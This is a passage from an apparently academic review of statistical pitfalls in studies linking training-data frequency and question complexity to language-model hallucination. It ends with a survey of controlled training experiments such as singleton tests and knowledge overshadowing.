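Hard questions could cause both false facts and false answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts with a false fact against the accuracy of attempts without one, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They interpret slopes below 1 as evidence that false facts lead to false answers. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, because some accuracy rates came from as few as ten attempts and random error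 in the rates on the horizontal axis would also flatten the line.

### Separating complexity from rarity

The number of facts a model has to combine has the best support as a cause of errors. The logic puzzles in the 2023 regression supplied every fact, so rarity cannot explain why GPT-4 failed more often on puzzles with more facts or rules. When models answer from memory, accuracy falls sharply as questions require more steps, but some of the fall comes from having more facts to recall. The evidence on wording is mixed because it depends on how researchers measure complexity. The evidence on relations goes against the simple claim, at least for unknown subjects. The amount of text needed to describe a subject is closest to what the claim originally meant by complexity, but the only evidence for its effect is the non-significant coefficients from 2023.

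None of these studies estimates separate effects of complexity and rarity on hallucination. Toroghi and colleagues come closest to isolating rarity, but they hold the reasoning fixed, so they can't measure what complexity adds. *MINTQA* would allow a better test because it records the popularity of every fact in a chain. A researcher could compare one-step and four-step questions made entirely of popular facts, do the same for unpopular facts, and count false answers separately from abstentions. If hallucination increased with the number of steps more than failures on the individual facts would predict, that would be good evidence that complexity has its own effect.

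## Statistical errors in these regressions

A study that measures frequency and complexity separately can still reach the wrong conclusion if its analysis is faulty. Some errors exaggerate a factor's effect, some hide it, and a few reverse its direction. Most have remedies that statisticians had already developed for medicine and the social sciences.

### Skewed counts and curved effects

Counts of mentions are so skewed that a few subjects can dominate an analysis. Suppose a study covers 1,000 subjects with 100 mentions each, 100 with 1,000, 10 with 10,000 and one with 100,000, and that the odds of hallucination halve with every tenfold increase in mentions, so that the hallucination rate falls from 40% for the rarest subjects to 8% for the most common one. The correlation between the rate and the raw count is only −0.38, because the most common subject accounts for 91% of the variance in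 the counts. The correlation between the rate and the logarithm of the count is almost −1.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers often add one to every count before taking it. If many subjects have no mentions, a separate yes-or-no predictor for them is better. The singleton theorems give a reason to expect a jump in the hallucination rate between zero mentions and one.

Logarithms don't solve the problem if the hallucination rate rises and then falls, which can happen when a model abstains on subjects completely unknown to it. In the invented example below, the last column is the share of questions the model cannot answer correctly, multiplied by how often it guesses on them.

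| Mentions | Knows the answer | Guesses when it does not know | Hallucination rate, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 70% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 90% | 1.8% |

A logistic regression on these figures, with equal numbers of questions in each row, gives an odds ratio of about 0.93 for each tenfold increase in mentions. A researcher who saw only that ratio would conclude that frequency hardly matters, although the rate rises and then falls, varying more than tenfold. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in errors that models made with near certainty.

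The remedy is to plot the hallucination rate in bands of frequency before fitting the regression, then let the regression follow a curve. The simplest way is to add the square of the logarithm of frequency as another predictor. A spline, which joins several short curves smoothly, can fit more complicated shapes but needs more data.

### Noise in the frequency proxy

If a frequency proxy is noisy, a regression can show an effect of complexity where none exists. Suppose that each standard deviation increase in true frequency, F, lowers the log odds of hallucination by 1, and that complexity, C, has no effect. F and C each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The researcher cannot observe F and uses a proxy, W = F + noise, with a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of its variance comes from F. The variance of W is therefore 1/0.6, or 1.67.

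To keep the algebra simple, suppose the researcher could observe the log odds directly and fit a straight line to them. The coefficients w (for the proxy) and c (for complexity) then have to satisfy two equations:

1.67w − 0.5c = −1

−0.5w + c = 0.5

The numbers on the left are the variances of the predictors and the covariance between them. Those on the right are each predictor's covariance with the log odds. From the second equation, c = 0.5 + 0.5w. Substituting this into the first gives 1.42w = −0.75, so w = −0.53 and c = 0.24. The regression therefore finds about half of the true frequency effect, plus an effect of complexity that does not exist. (The −0.53 is per standard deviation of true frequency. Per standard deviation of the proxy, it is −0.68. In an actual logistic regression, the coefficients would be about 5% closer to zero.)

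The false effect arises because complexity is correlated with frequency even after controlling for the proxy. For instance, among subjects with the same number of page views, the more complex ones tend to appear less often in the corpus, so the model makes more errors about them.

For a true frequency effect β, a reliability λ and a correlation r between frequency and complexity, the general results are

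frequency coefficient = β × λ(1 − r²) / (1 − λr²)

false complexity coefficient = β × r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

With β = −1 and r = −0.5, they give:

| Reliability of the proxy | Frequency coefficient | Complexity coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.75 | +0.13 |
| 0.6 | −0.53 | +0.24 |
| 0.4 | −0.33 | +0.33 |

At a reliability of 0.4, the two factors seem equally important, although only frequency has any effect.

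If frequency and complexity rise together, the false coefficient is negative. With r = +0.5 and a reliability of 0.6, it is −0.24, which would cancel a true complexity effect of +0.24. A positive correlation is probably more realistic when article length measures complexity, because well-known subjects tend to have long articles. If so, noise in the frequency measure would have made the complexity coefficients Du and colleagues reported too low.

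Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days of data and adjusted for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. Ice cream sales still predicted deaths, with a correlation of 0.33. When they adjusted for the actual temperature instead, the correlation was −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings failed to remove the false link 92% of the time.

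More data make this error worse, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the false effect. One of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios had 30,000 observations, weak correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 76% of the time. Even at a reliability of 0.8, it gave one 25% of the time.

They also show that two noisy measures of the same thing can look like two separate causes. With 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying factor and the outcome, both measures were significant more than 65% of the time. Page views and article length could both predict hallucination only because each is an imperfect measure of fame. In that case, both coefficients would be negative, so this mechanism cannot explain a finding that longer articles go with more errors.

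Watson and colleagues assume that errors in their automated labels would weaken the estimated effects but not reverse their signs. This is right for a single predictor with random errors, but not for several correlated predictors. In the example with r = +0.5, a true complexity effect of +0.10 would appear as −0.14.

The best remedy is to count mentions in the model's own corpus. If that is impossible, the researcher can correct for the noise. If the proxy's reliability is known to be 0.6, 40% of its variance is noise, and removing that noise changes 1.67 to 1 in the first equation. Solving the equations then gives the true values, −1 and 0. Structural equation models, which treat the true quantity as an unobserved variable, make this correction as part of the fit. If the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values to see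 whether the conclusion changes.

An open corpus can be used to roughly estimate a proxy's reliability, which is the square of the correlation between the proxy and the true count. Mozafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.755 for page views, which implies a reliability of about 0.57. But among their rare entities the correlation was 0.101, which implies a reliability of only 0.01. Page views therefore contain almost no information about the true counts of these entities, and no correction can make up for that.

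### Overlapping predictors and confounders

Even with perfect measurement, it is hard to separate the effects of two factors that rise and fall together. If their correlation is r, the standard error of each coefficient (the typical size of its chance error) is multiplied by 1/√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 increases it by only 15%, but a correlation of 0.9 makes it 2.3 times as large, and the study would need about five times as many items to compensate.

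Dropping one of the predictors makes the results look more precise but biases them. If the true effects are −1 for frequency and +0.3 for complexity, and the correlation between the two predictors is 0.5, a regression on frequency alone estimates its effect as −1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or −0.85. A better approach is to remove the correlation by choosing equal numbers of rare simple, rare complex, common simple and common complex subjects.

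The regression by Watson and colleagues shows how much overlap between features can matter. A mismatch between a question and the type of task was associated with higher risk on its own (correlation 0.15), but with slightly lower risk once the other features were in the regression (odds ratio 0.94). Both p-values were below 0.00001.

Leaving a confounder out of the regression causes a similar problem. Suppose a model invents an answer to 10% of questions about a subject's country and 50% of questions about exact dates, regardless of how common the subject is. If 80% of the questions about common subjects ask for a country, but only 20% of those about rare subjects do, and the rest ask for dates, the model invents answers to 18% of questions about common subjects and 42% of those about rare ones. The odds ratio is 0.30, which looks like a strong effect of frequency even though frequency has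 no effect. Asking the same questions about every subject removes this bias, as does adding answer type to the regression.

Several other confounders are likely in studies of hallucination:

- **Domain.** Medicine and law have many rare terms, and they also demand precise answers.
- **Age of the topic.** Older topics have had more time to accumulate text. Recent ones may also have changed since the model's training ended, which makes correct-looking answers out of date.
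- **Language.** A Korean village may be rare in English text but common in Korean text, and a model can learn about it from both.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* reports that models were slightly more likely (a correlation of 0.09) to invent codes for concepts deeper in the SNOMED hierarchy, which are more specific. This might be because specific concepts are harder, but the researchers suggest that models have seen the codes for general concepts more often. A regression on both depth and code frequency could help distinguish the two explanations.

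Researchers should choose confounders from knowledge of the subject, not by testing each one for significance. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* collects published claims that a variable "could not confound" a result because it had no significant association with the outcome. In a small study, a variable can easily fail that test and still distort the result. Adjusting for consequences of frequency, such as the model's confidence, is also a mistake. If a model is right more often about common subjects because it learned them better in training, comparing only answers with equal confidence removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

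### A narrow range of frequency

Du and colleagues sampled only rare terms, which made their estimates less precise. If the standard deviation of log frequency in a sample is 0.3 times that in the full population, the effect of each tenfold increase in frequency is unchanged, but its standard error is 3.3 times as large. A study would then need about 11 times as many items for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 in the full population would fall to 0.17 in the sample.

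A narrow range also makes noise more harmful, because the true variation shrinks while the noise stays the same. A proxy with a reliability of 0.6 in the full population would have a reliability of only 0.12 in this sample.

Standardising within the sample also makes the coefficient depend on how widely the number of mentions varies in that sample. A coefficient of −1 per standard deviation in the full population becomes −0.3 in the narrow sample, even though the model hasn't changed. Stating the effect for each tenfold increase in mentions avoids this. The sample should contain similar numbers of subjects from each tenfold band, because a random sample would consist almost entirely of rarely mentioned ones.

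### Dropping abstentions

Many studies discard abstentions and analyse only the attempted answers. This gives a fair description of the answers users see, but it can bias an estimate of how frequency affects a model's knowledge, because a model that often abstains on rare subjects attempts mainly the easiest questions about them.

Suppose that half of the questions are easy for some reason the researcher has not measured, and that there are 100 questions of each kind:

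| | Common, easy | Common, hard | Rare, easy | Rare, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 100 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong | 10% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Wrong answers given | 10 | 40 | 16 | 7 |

The model is less accurate about rare subjects on both easy and hard questions. If it had to answer everything, it would be wrong on 30% of questions about common subjects and 45% of those about rare ones. Dropping the abstentions reverses the apparent effect of frequency, with error rates among attempted answers of 28% (50/180) for common subjects and 26% (23/90) for rare ones.

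A better analysis treats correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate outcomes. Multinomial logistic regression, which extends ordinary logistic regression to more than two outcomes, estimates one set of coefficients for wrong against correct answers and another for abstentions against correct answers. This shows whether rarity leads to errors or to abstentions, but not how the model would have answered had it not abstained. To find that out, the researcher can ask the questions again and require an answer.

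The prompt that Smith and colleagues used came close to this. They requested 9,120 references and received 8,913 (98%), and the smallest models accounted for most of the shortfall. Abstention therefore cannot have distorted their results much, although the results may not apply to assistants that are free to decline.

### The precision of a coefficient

GPT-4 hallucinated on 39 of Du and colleagues' 200 terms (19.5%), a small number for a regression with two predictors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a rate p from n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so GPT-4's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 25%.

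For a logistic coefficient on a standardised predictor (one measured in standard deviations), the standard error is approximately

1 / √(n × p(1 − p) × (1 − r²))

where r is again the correlation between the two predictors. If Du and colleagues standardised their predictors and the two were uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.18. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.21, and the interval for GPT-4's complexity coefficient of 0.26 runs from −0.14 to 0.66.

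The published significance marks support the larger standard error. GPT-4's complexity coefficient implies only that the standard error is at least 0.16, but its frequency coefficient has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, which implies a standard error between 0.21 and 0.27. In a regression with two standardised predictors, both coefficients have about the same standard error, so the confidence interval for complexity is roughly −0.1 to 0.7, or slightly wider. The study would have needed about 1,000 terms to have an 80% chance of detecting a true coefficient of 0.26.

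These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that error bars based on it are usually far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. As an extreme example, if a model makes no errors on 20 questions about famous people, the standard formula gives an error rate of 0% with no uncertainty. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every rate as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 16%. In a logistic regression, a group with no errors can push a coefficient towards infinity. A mild prior against extreme coefficients prevents this.

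Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Each additional answer helps less, because the differences between questions remain. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance.

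When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their totals. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one-third, but the formula in the same paper gives one-half.)

### Repeated topics and models

Smith and colleagues fitted their curve to 384 scores, one for each combination of 16 models and 24 topics. The study contains only 24 different frequencies, so these scores are not 384 independent pieces of evidence about frequency. If a topic is hard for some unmeasured reason, it lowers up to 16 scores.

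The effect on the standard error depends on how similar the errors within a topic are. If each topic appears m times and the correlation between its errors is k, the variance of the frequency coefficient grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × k

With m = 16 and k = 0.3, the factor is 5.5, so the 384 scores carry about as much information on frequency as 70 independent ones. Smith and colleagues reported a frequency coefficient of 0.46 with a standard error of 0.04. Correcting for this clustering would raise the standard error to about 0.09. In the worst case, with k = 1, it would be 0.16, and the coefficient would still be almost three standard errors from zero. The frequency effect is therefore probably real, but the estimate is much less precise than reported. Smith and colleagues say that clustering would widen their intervals and that readers should treat the standard errors as descriptive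 only.

Clustering can also increase standard errors in ordinary benchmarks. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for clusters. It was almost twice as large for a set of mathematics questions translated into many languages.

Clustered standard errors can themselves be too small if there are few clusters, and 24 is not many. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites corrections for this by Bell and McCaffrey (2002) and by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008). Researchers can use existing software for the basic methods. For example, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons of models.

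*Wrong with Confidence* dealt with clustering by giving each model and each question a random intercept. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. For model i and question j, it might be

log odds = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + u(i) + v(j)

Here u(i) is the adjustment for model i and v(j) is the adjustment for question j. The method assumes that both adjustments follow a bell curve. It also assumes that they are unrelated to the predictors, so it does not remove confounding. A more flexible version lets b1 differ between models, which is useful because Smith and colleagues found almost no link with frequency for two of the strongest models.

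*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed-effects models for AI testing and applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about rare subjects in general concerns the wider population, so its interval has to allow for the choice of questions. The mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian framework of this kind, HiBayES.

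### Many tests at once

A study that runs many tests will probably find a statistically significant result by chance. If no predictor has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^k for k tests. For 20 tests, that is 64%.

Du and colleagues reported 27 usable coefficients across their three tasks. If no predictor had an effect, we would expect one or two of these coefficients to be significant at the 5% level, but ten were. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the results as a whole, although the tests are not independent, because the models answered the same questions. Chance could still explain any single result, such as the finding that the number of rules mattered for GPT-4 but not for the other models.

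The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/27, or about 0.002. Holm's method is less strict and protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/27, the next with 0.05/26, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Neither method helps if a researcher tries several measures of complexity and reports only the one that worked, so researchers should choose the main measure before collecting the data.

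### Comparing coefficients between models

Du and colleagues compared frequency coefficients between models, but such comparisons can mislead even if every coefficient is estimated precisely. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains that a logistic coefficient shrinks towards zero when the regression omits a factor that affects the outcome, even if that factor is uncorrelated with the predictors. Omitting such a factor would not bias the coefficients in ordinary linear regression.

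Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard, for both rare and common subjects. Being common halves the odds of hallucination in each half:

| Questions | Rare subjects | Common subjects | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.50 |
| Hard | 90.9% | 83.3% | 0.50 |
| All | 50.0% | 44.0% | 0.79 |

A regression that includes difficulty gives an odds ratio of 0.50, and one that omits it gives 0.79. Both are valid, because the first is the odds ratio for questions of a given difficulty and the second is the odds ratio across a mixture of questions.

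If an omitted factor has a variance of s² on the log-odds scale, and is unrelated to the predictors, Mood's formula for the estimated coefficient is approximately

true coefficient × √(3.29 / (3.29 + s²))

Logistic regression assumes that unexplained differences have a variance of 3.29. *Wrong with Confidence* estimated a standard deviation of 2.8 for question difficulty. If an unmeasured factor of that size affected GPT-3 but not GPT-4, a true frequency coefficient of −0.53 for both models would appear as about −0.29 for GPT-3. Du and colleagues reported −0.22 for GPT-3. The difference between the two models' coefficients may therefore have little to do with how sensitive the models are to frequency.

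Mood's main remedy is to report the average change in probability. In the table, being common lowers the error rate by 4.3 percentage points for easy questions and 7.6 for hard ones, an average of 6 points. The last row also shows a drop of 6 points, so leaving out difficulty does not change the average. In one of Mood's artificial datasets, adding an unrelated predictor raised the logistic coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but left the average effect on probability at 0.14. The average change still depends on how common errors are, and reporting it does not remove bias from an omitted factor correlated with frequency.

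Buis (2015) published a reply, *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. Odds ratios remain useful for some purposes. As Mood also notes, omitting an unrelated factor does not change the sign of a coefficient or which predictor in a regression has the largest effect.

### Grading errors that depend on frequency

A grader that makes more mistakes about rare subjects can create a frequency effect where none exists. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are false for both common and rare subjects, and an automated grader catches every false claim. It also wrongly rejects 2% of true claims about common subjects and 15% of true claims about rare ones. The measured hallucination rates are then 21.6% for common subjects and 32% for rare ones, and the odds ratio for common relative to rare subjects is 0.59.

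The researcher can correct each rate if people have checked the grader separately on rare and common subjects. Let f be the share of true claims that the grader rejects, and s the share of false claims that it rejects. Then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the rare subjects, this gives (0.32 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 20%, the correct value. Using a single f for all subjects would leave much of the false effect in place. Checking about 200 true claims in each frequency band would be enough to estimate an f of 15% to within about 5 percentage points.

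Smith and colleagues tested whether their results depended on their scoring system by counting only whether a model gave the exact title of a real paper. The fit was almost the same, which suggests that the weights for authors, years and journals had little effect on the results. But if the verification service tended to miss obscure papers, both scores would probably be less accurate.

### Small p-values and weak predictions

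The link between the frequency of medical concepts and hallucination was very weak, but it had a small p-value because the sample was large. For a correlation r in a sample of n, the test statistic is roughly r × √n, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Watson and colleagues used 369,837 questions, so any correlation stronger than about 0.003 is significant. The correlation between how specialised a question's domain was and risk was −0.013, with a p-value below 0.00001, but specialisation accounted for less than 0.02% of the variation. It had no significant effect in their regression, which included the other features.

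Depth in the SNOMED hierarchy is a similar case, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻²² but only 0.8% of the variation.

To measure how useful frequency and complexity are as predictors, a researcher should fit the regression on some subjects and test it on others. Splitting the data by question is not enough if several questions concern the same subject, because the regression could then be tested on subjects it was fitted on. The AUROC on the new subjects measures how well the regression ranks hallucinated answers above correct ones. A comparison with a simpler predictor, such as the model's own confidence, shows whether frequency and complexity add anything. Watson and colleagues refitted their regression leaving out one dataset at a time. The coefficients of the main features kept their signs, which is better evidence than the p-values that the results generalise.

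### A procedure for a sound study

A researcher who wants to estimate the effects of frequency and complexity could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the main hypothesis, the denominator and the analysis before collecting data. For example: "Among all questions, each tenfold increase in documents that state a fact lowers the odds of a false answer, for questions that require the same number of facts."
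2. Choose models with a public pretraining corpus. Count the documents that contain both the subject and the answer, and read a sample to estimate how many of them actually state the fact.
3. Choose a measure of complexity that uses neither article length nor the models' errors, such as the number of facts an answer has to combine.
4. Select subjects from every tenfold band of frequency, with similar numbers at each level of complexity. For questions that combine several facts, record the frequency of each fact. Balance domain, age of topic, language and answer type across the bands.
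5. Run a small pilot, then simulate the full study with the pilot's error rates to find out how many subjects it needs.
6. Ask all the questions in the same format, several times each. Run one version in which the model may abstain and another in which it must answer.
7. Grade each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. Have people check a sample from every frequency band without knowing which band it came from.
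8. Plot the three outcomes against the logarithm of frequency, separately for each level of complexity.
9. Fit a mixed-effects regression with log frequency, its square, complexity, the product of frequency and complexity, and the confounders. Include adjustments for each subject, question and model, and let the frequency effect differ between models.
10. Repeat the analysis with corrected grades, with several plausible reliabilities for the frequency measure, and with each domain left out in turn.
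11. Test the predictions on subjects that played no part in the fit.
12. Report the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each band, and the average change in probability for each predictor with its confidence interval. Publish the individual answers and grades so that others can try a different denominator or model.

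## Experiments that change frequency or the model's sense of what it knows

A regression can adjust only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and measured. In an experiment, the researcher sets how often each fact appears in the training text. If the researcher invents the facts and assigns their frequencies at random, popularity and topic can't confound the result. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment used a real corpus, which doesn't allow such exact control.

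Most of these experiments use invented biographies. A program gives each of thousands of fictional people a random birth date, birthplace, university and employer, and puts these details into template sentences. Because the details are random, a model can answer questions about them correctly only by remembering them or by making a lucky guess.

### Storage at different numbers of exposures

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. They estimated how many bits of biographical information each model had stored. They counted one exposure each time a fact appeared in training, whether in new wording or in a repeated document.

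The models could store about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact and about 1 bit with 100, so cutting exposure by 90% only halved their capacity. Each person's details, excluding the name, amount to 47.6 bits. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the details of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million after 100.

The other text in the corpus made a much larger difference. Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk", text with little useful knowledge, for every token of biography. The table gives the approximate capacity for useful facts, inferred from their results.

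| Exposures of each useful fact | Bits per parameter, with junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 |

At 100 exposures, the junk data reduced the models' capacity by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker before every biography, similar to putting a website's name before its text, the reduction was only a factor of 2. The models had learned, without being told, which source was worth storing. A model may therefore learn more from a hundred mentions on Wikipedia than from a hundred mentions on low-quality sites, although a count of mentions would treat them as equal.

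Allen-Zhu and Li measured only storage, not hallucination.

### When a model begins to hallucinate

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a 44-million-parameter model through training on similar biographies. They tested it on each person with sentences whose wording it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

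The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each birthplace, university and employer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that has no information about individuals. It began to connect particular people with their details only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which makes sense because each person appears less often when the training data covers more people.

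During the plateau, the model was learning to use the person's name when predicting a detail. To check that this caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses, from a model that had passed the plateau. They imposed these patterns on a new model from the start of its training, and the plateau disappeared.

They also tested the original model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each one a probability of 0.5%, which produces an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ln 200, or 5.3. If the model instead gives 60% to one birthplace at random and splits the rest equally, its average loss is 6.2. A loss above 5.3 therefore indicates unjustified confidence. The loss on the 16,000 people rose above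 the equivalent baseline shortly after the plateau, just as the model began to learn about the people in its training data.

This measures false confidence, not false answers. The sentences required a birthplace, so in the example even the ideal model would choose the wrong one 99.5% of the time. The model was less confident about people who were not in its training data than about those who were, so low confidence was still some indication of error.

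Another of their experiments tested frequency by making 8,000 of 128,000 invented people "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. After training, the model predicted the celebrities' details confidently and correctly, but its accuracy for the other 120,000 was about 50%. The two groups were otherwise alike, so this is strong evidence that low frequency causes errors, at least when a model can't abstain.

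Further training on the 120,000 less common people raised accuracy on them from 50% to nearly 70%, without a sudden loss of other knowledge. This gives some support to Du and colleagues' suggestion that developers give rare examples more weight. But when the model was trained on entirely new people, within about a hundred steps it lost much of its accuracy on the people from its earlier training, and it learned about the new ones more slowly. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

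Training sometimes went better when some people appeared more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues set how often each person appeared with a power law and varied its exponent, where 0 makes all frequencies equal and 1 gives Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest at exponents of 0.6 to 0.8. A plausible reason is that the model sees the common people often enough to learn how to look up a detail from a name, and can then apply the same skill to rare people. After the plateau, though, an uneven distribution slows learning about the rare people, so it was most useful when there were many people or little time to train.

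### A test of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the share of singletons, as Kalai and Vempala's theorem suggests. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from IMDb.

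Miao and Kearns varied the singleton share by changing the shape of the Pareto distribution from which they drew the number of copies of each statement. A Pareto distribution gives many statements a few copies and a few statements very many. For each setting, they trained a model on 10,000 sampled statements and had it generate 10,000 more. The share of generated statements that were hallucinations rose roughly linearly, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton.

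The theorem's lower limit on the hallucination rate is roughly the singleton share minus miscalibration, so with only singletons, the rate can be as low as 50% only if the model is badly miscalibrated. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton share, which fits the theorem.

However, the design also changes how many different facts the model must learn. A sample of 10,000 statements contains 10,000 facts if all are singletons, but only 1,000 if each appears ten times. A bigram model invents films by joining parts of real ones. After a genre, for example, it may pick the year of any film in that genre. More films give it more ways to make this mistake, so some of the rise may come from the number of facts rather than their rarity.

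Miao and Kearns then trained four existing language models on invented biographies and tried to change calibration without changing the singleton share. In one test, 27.65% of the biographies were singletons. For the last third of training, they showed the model T5-Small a random 5% of the biographies ten times as often. As the theorem allows, its miscalibration rose and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on prompted questions stayed roughly the same.

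But repeating a biography also makes its facts more frequent. If we count the repeated copies, the singleton share falls from about 28% to about 18%. Within the theory, Miao and Kearns were right to use the original share, since copying a document doesn't add any of the facts missing from the sample. We still can't tell from the experiment whether the improvement came from worse calibration or from more exposure to some of the facts. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that the model may also become more likely to generate the repeated biographies. It would then hallucinate less partly because it generates less new content, as in Das and Srivastava's theorem.

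The result also depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which has the same basic design as most current language models, late repetition increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had little effect. Developers therefore can't assume that they would see the 40% reduction in their own models. The published version, from February 2026, lists "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech as reviewers, presumably Kalai and Vempala. If so, they were well qualified to check how the paper used their theorem, but they also had a stake in the work.

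### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

The experiments so far varied a fact's own frequency, but the frequency of competing facts can matter too. For example, a model asked about a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un", which matches the country but not the profession. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing, in which a common association displaces a rarer one that shares some of its words.

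Researchers studied overshadowing by training models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements made of random tokens. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" illustrate the structure. Both phrases begin with "Happy", and the next word, "New" or "Groundhog", determines the ending. If the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common phrase has overshadowed the rarer one.

Let m be the number of common statements in a pair of sets and n the number of rarer ones. The relative popularity is P = m/n. The relative hallucination rate is

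R = (share of rarer prompts that get the common answer) / (share of common prompts that get the common answer)

If a model correctly completes 90% of the common prompts but gives the same kind of ending to 36% of the rarer ones, R is 0.40. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested values of P from 2 to 100 and found that R followed

R = α × log(P/Pc)

where α and Pc are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to R. With invented values of α = 0.3 and Pc = 1, and logarithms to base 10, R would be 0.09 at a ratio of 2 to 1, 0.30 at 10 to 1 and 0.60 at 100 to 1.

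They then used the law to predict hallucination in existing models that they had fine-tuned on questions about invented facts. The average relative error was 8.0%, so if the actual rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be off by about four percentage points. The fit is good, but the law can't hold for every ratio. With the invented constants, R would pass 1 at a ratio of about 2,200 to 1, and some entities in a real corpus are millions of times more common than others. The artificial corpus was also tiny, at 19.6 million tokens according to the paper's text or 1.96 million according to a table, while developers train modern models on trillions.

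Overshadowing means that the high frequency of one fact can cause errors about another. If m grows while n stays the same, the law predicts more hallucination about the rarer fact, even though it appears in the training data just as often. A regression that includes only a fact's own count would miss this effect, so researchers should also count the fact's strongest competitor. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, found that hallucination grows with the imbalance between the two counts.

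Commercial-scale models make similar-looking errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". Its answer included Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. When asked for a famous African machine learning researcher, a Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. These are single examples, and nobody changed the models' training data, so they illustrate overshadowing but don't prove that it caused the errors.

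A change to how models choose words gives better evidence that the rarer fact was often still available. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the overshadowed word from a prompt, then subtracted each answer's log probability under the shortened prompt from its log probability under the full one. An answer such as "Yoshua Bengio", which is likely with or without the word "African", loses much of its advantage. On artificial statements, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training, so the model must already have stored many of the facts it got wrong.

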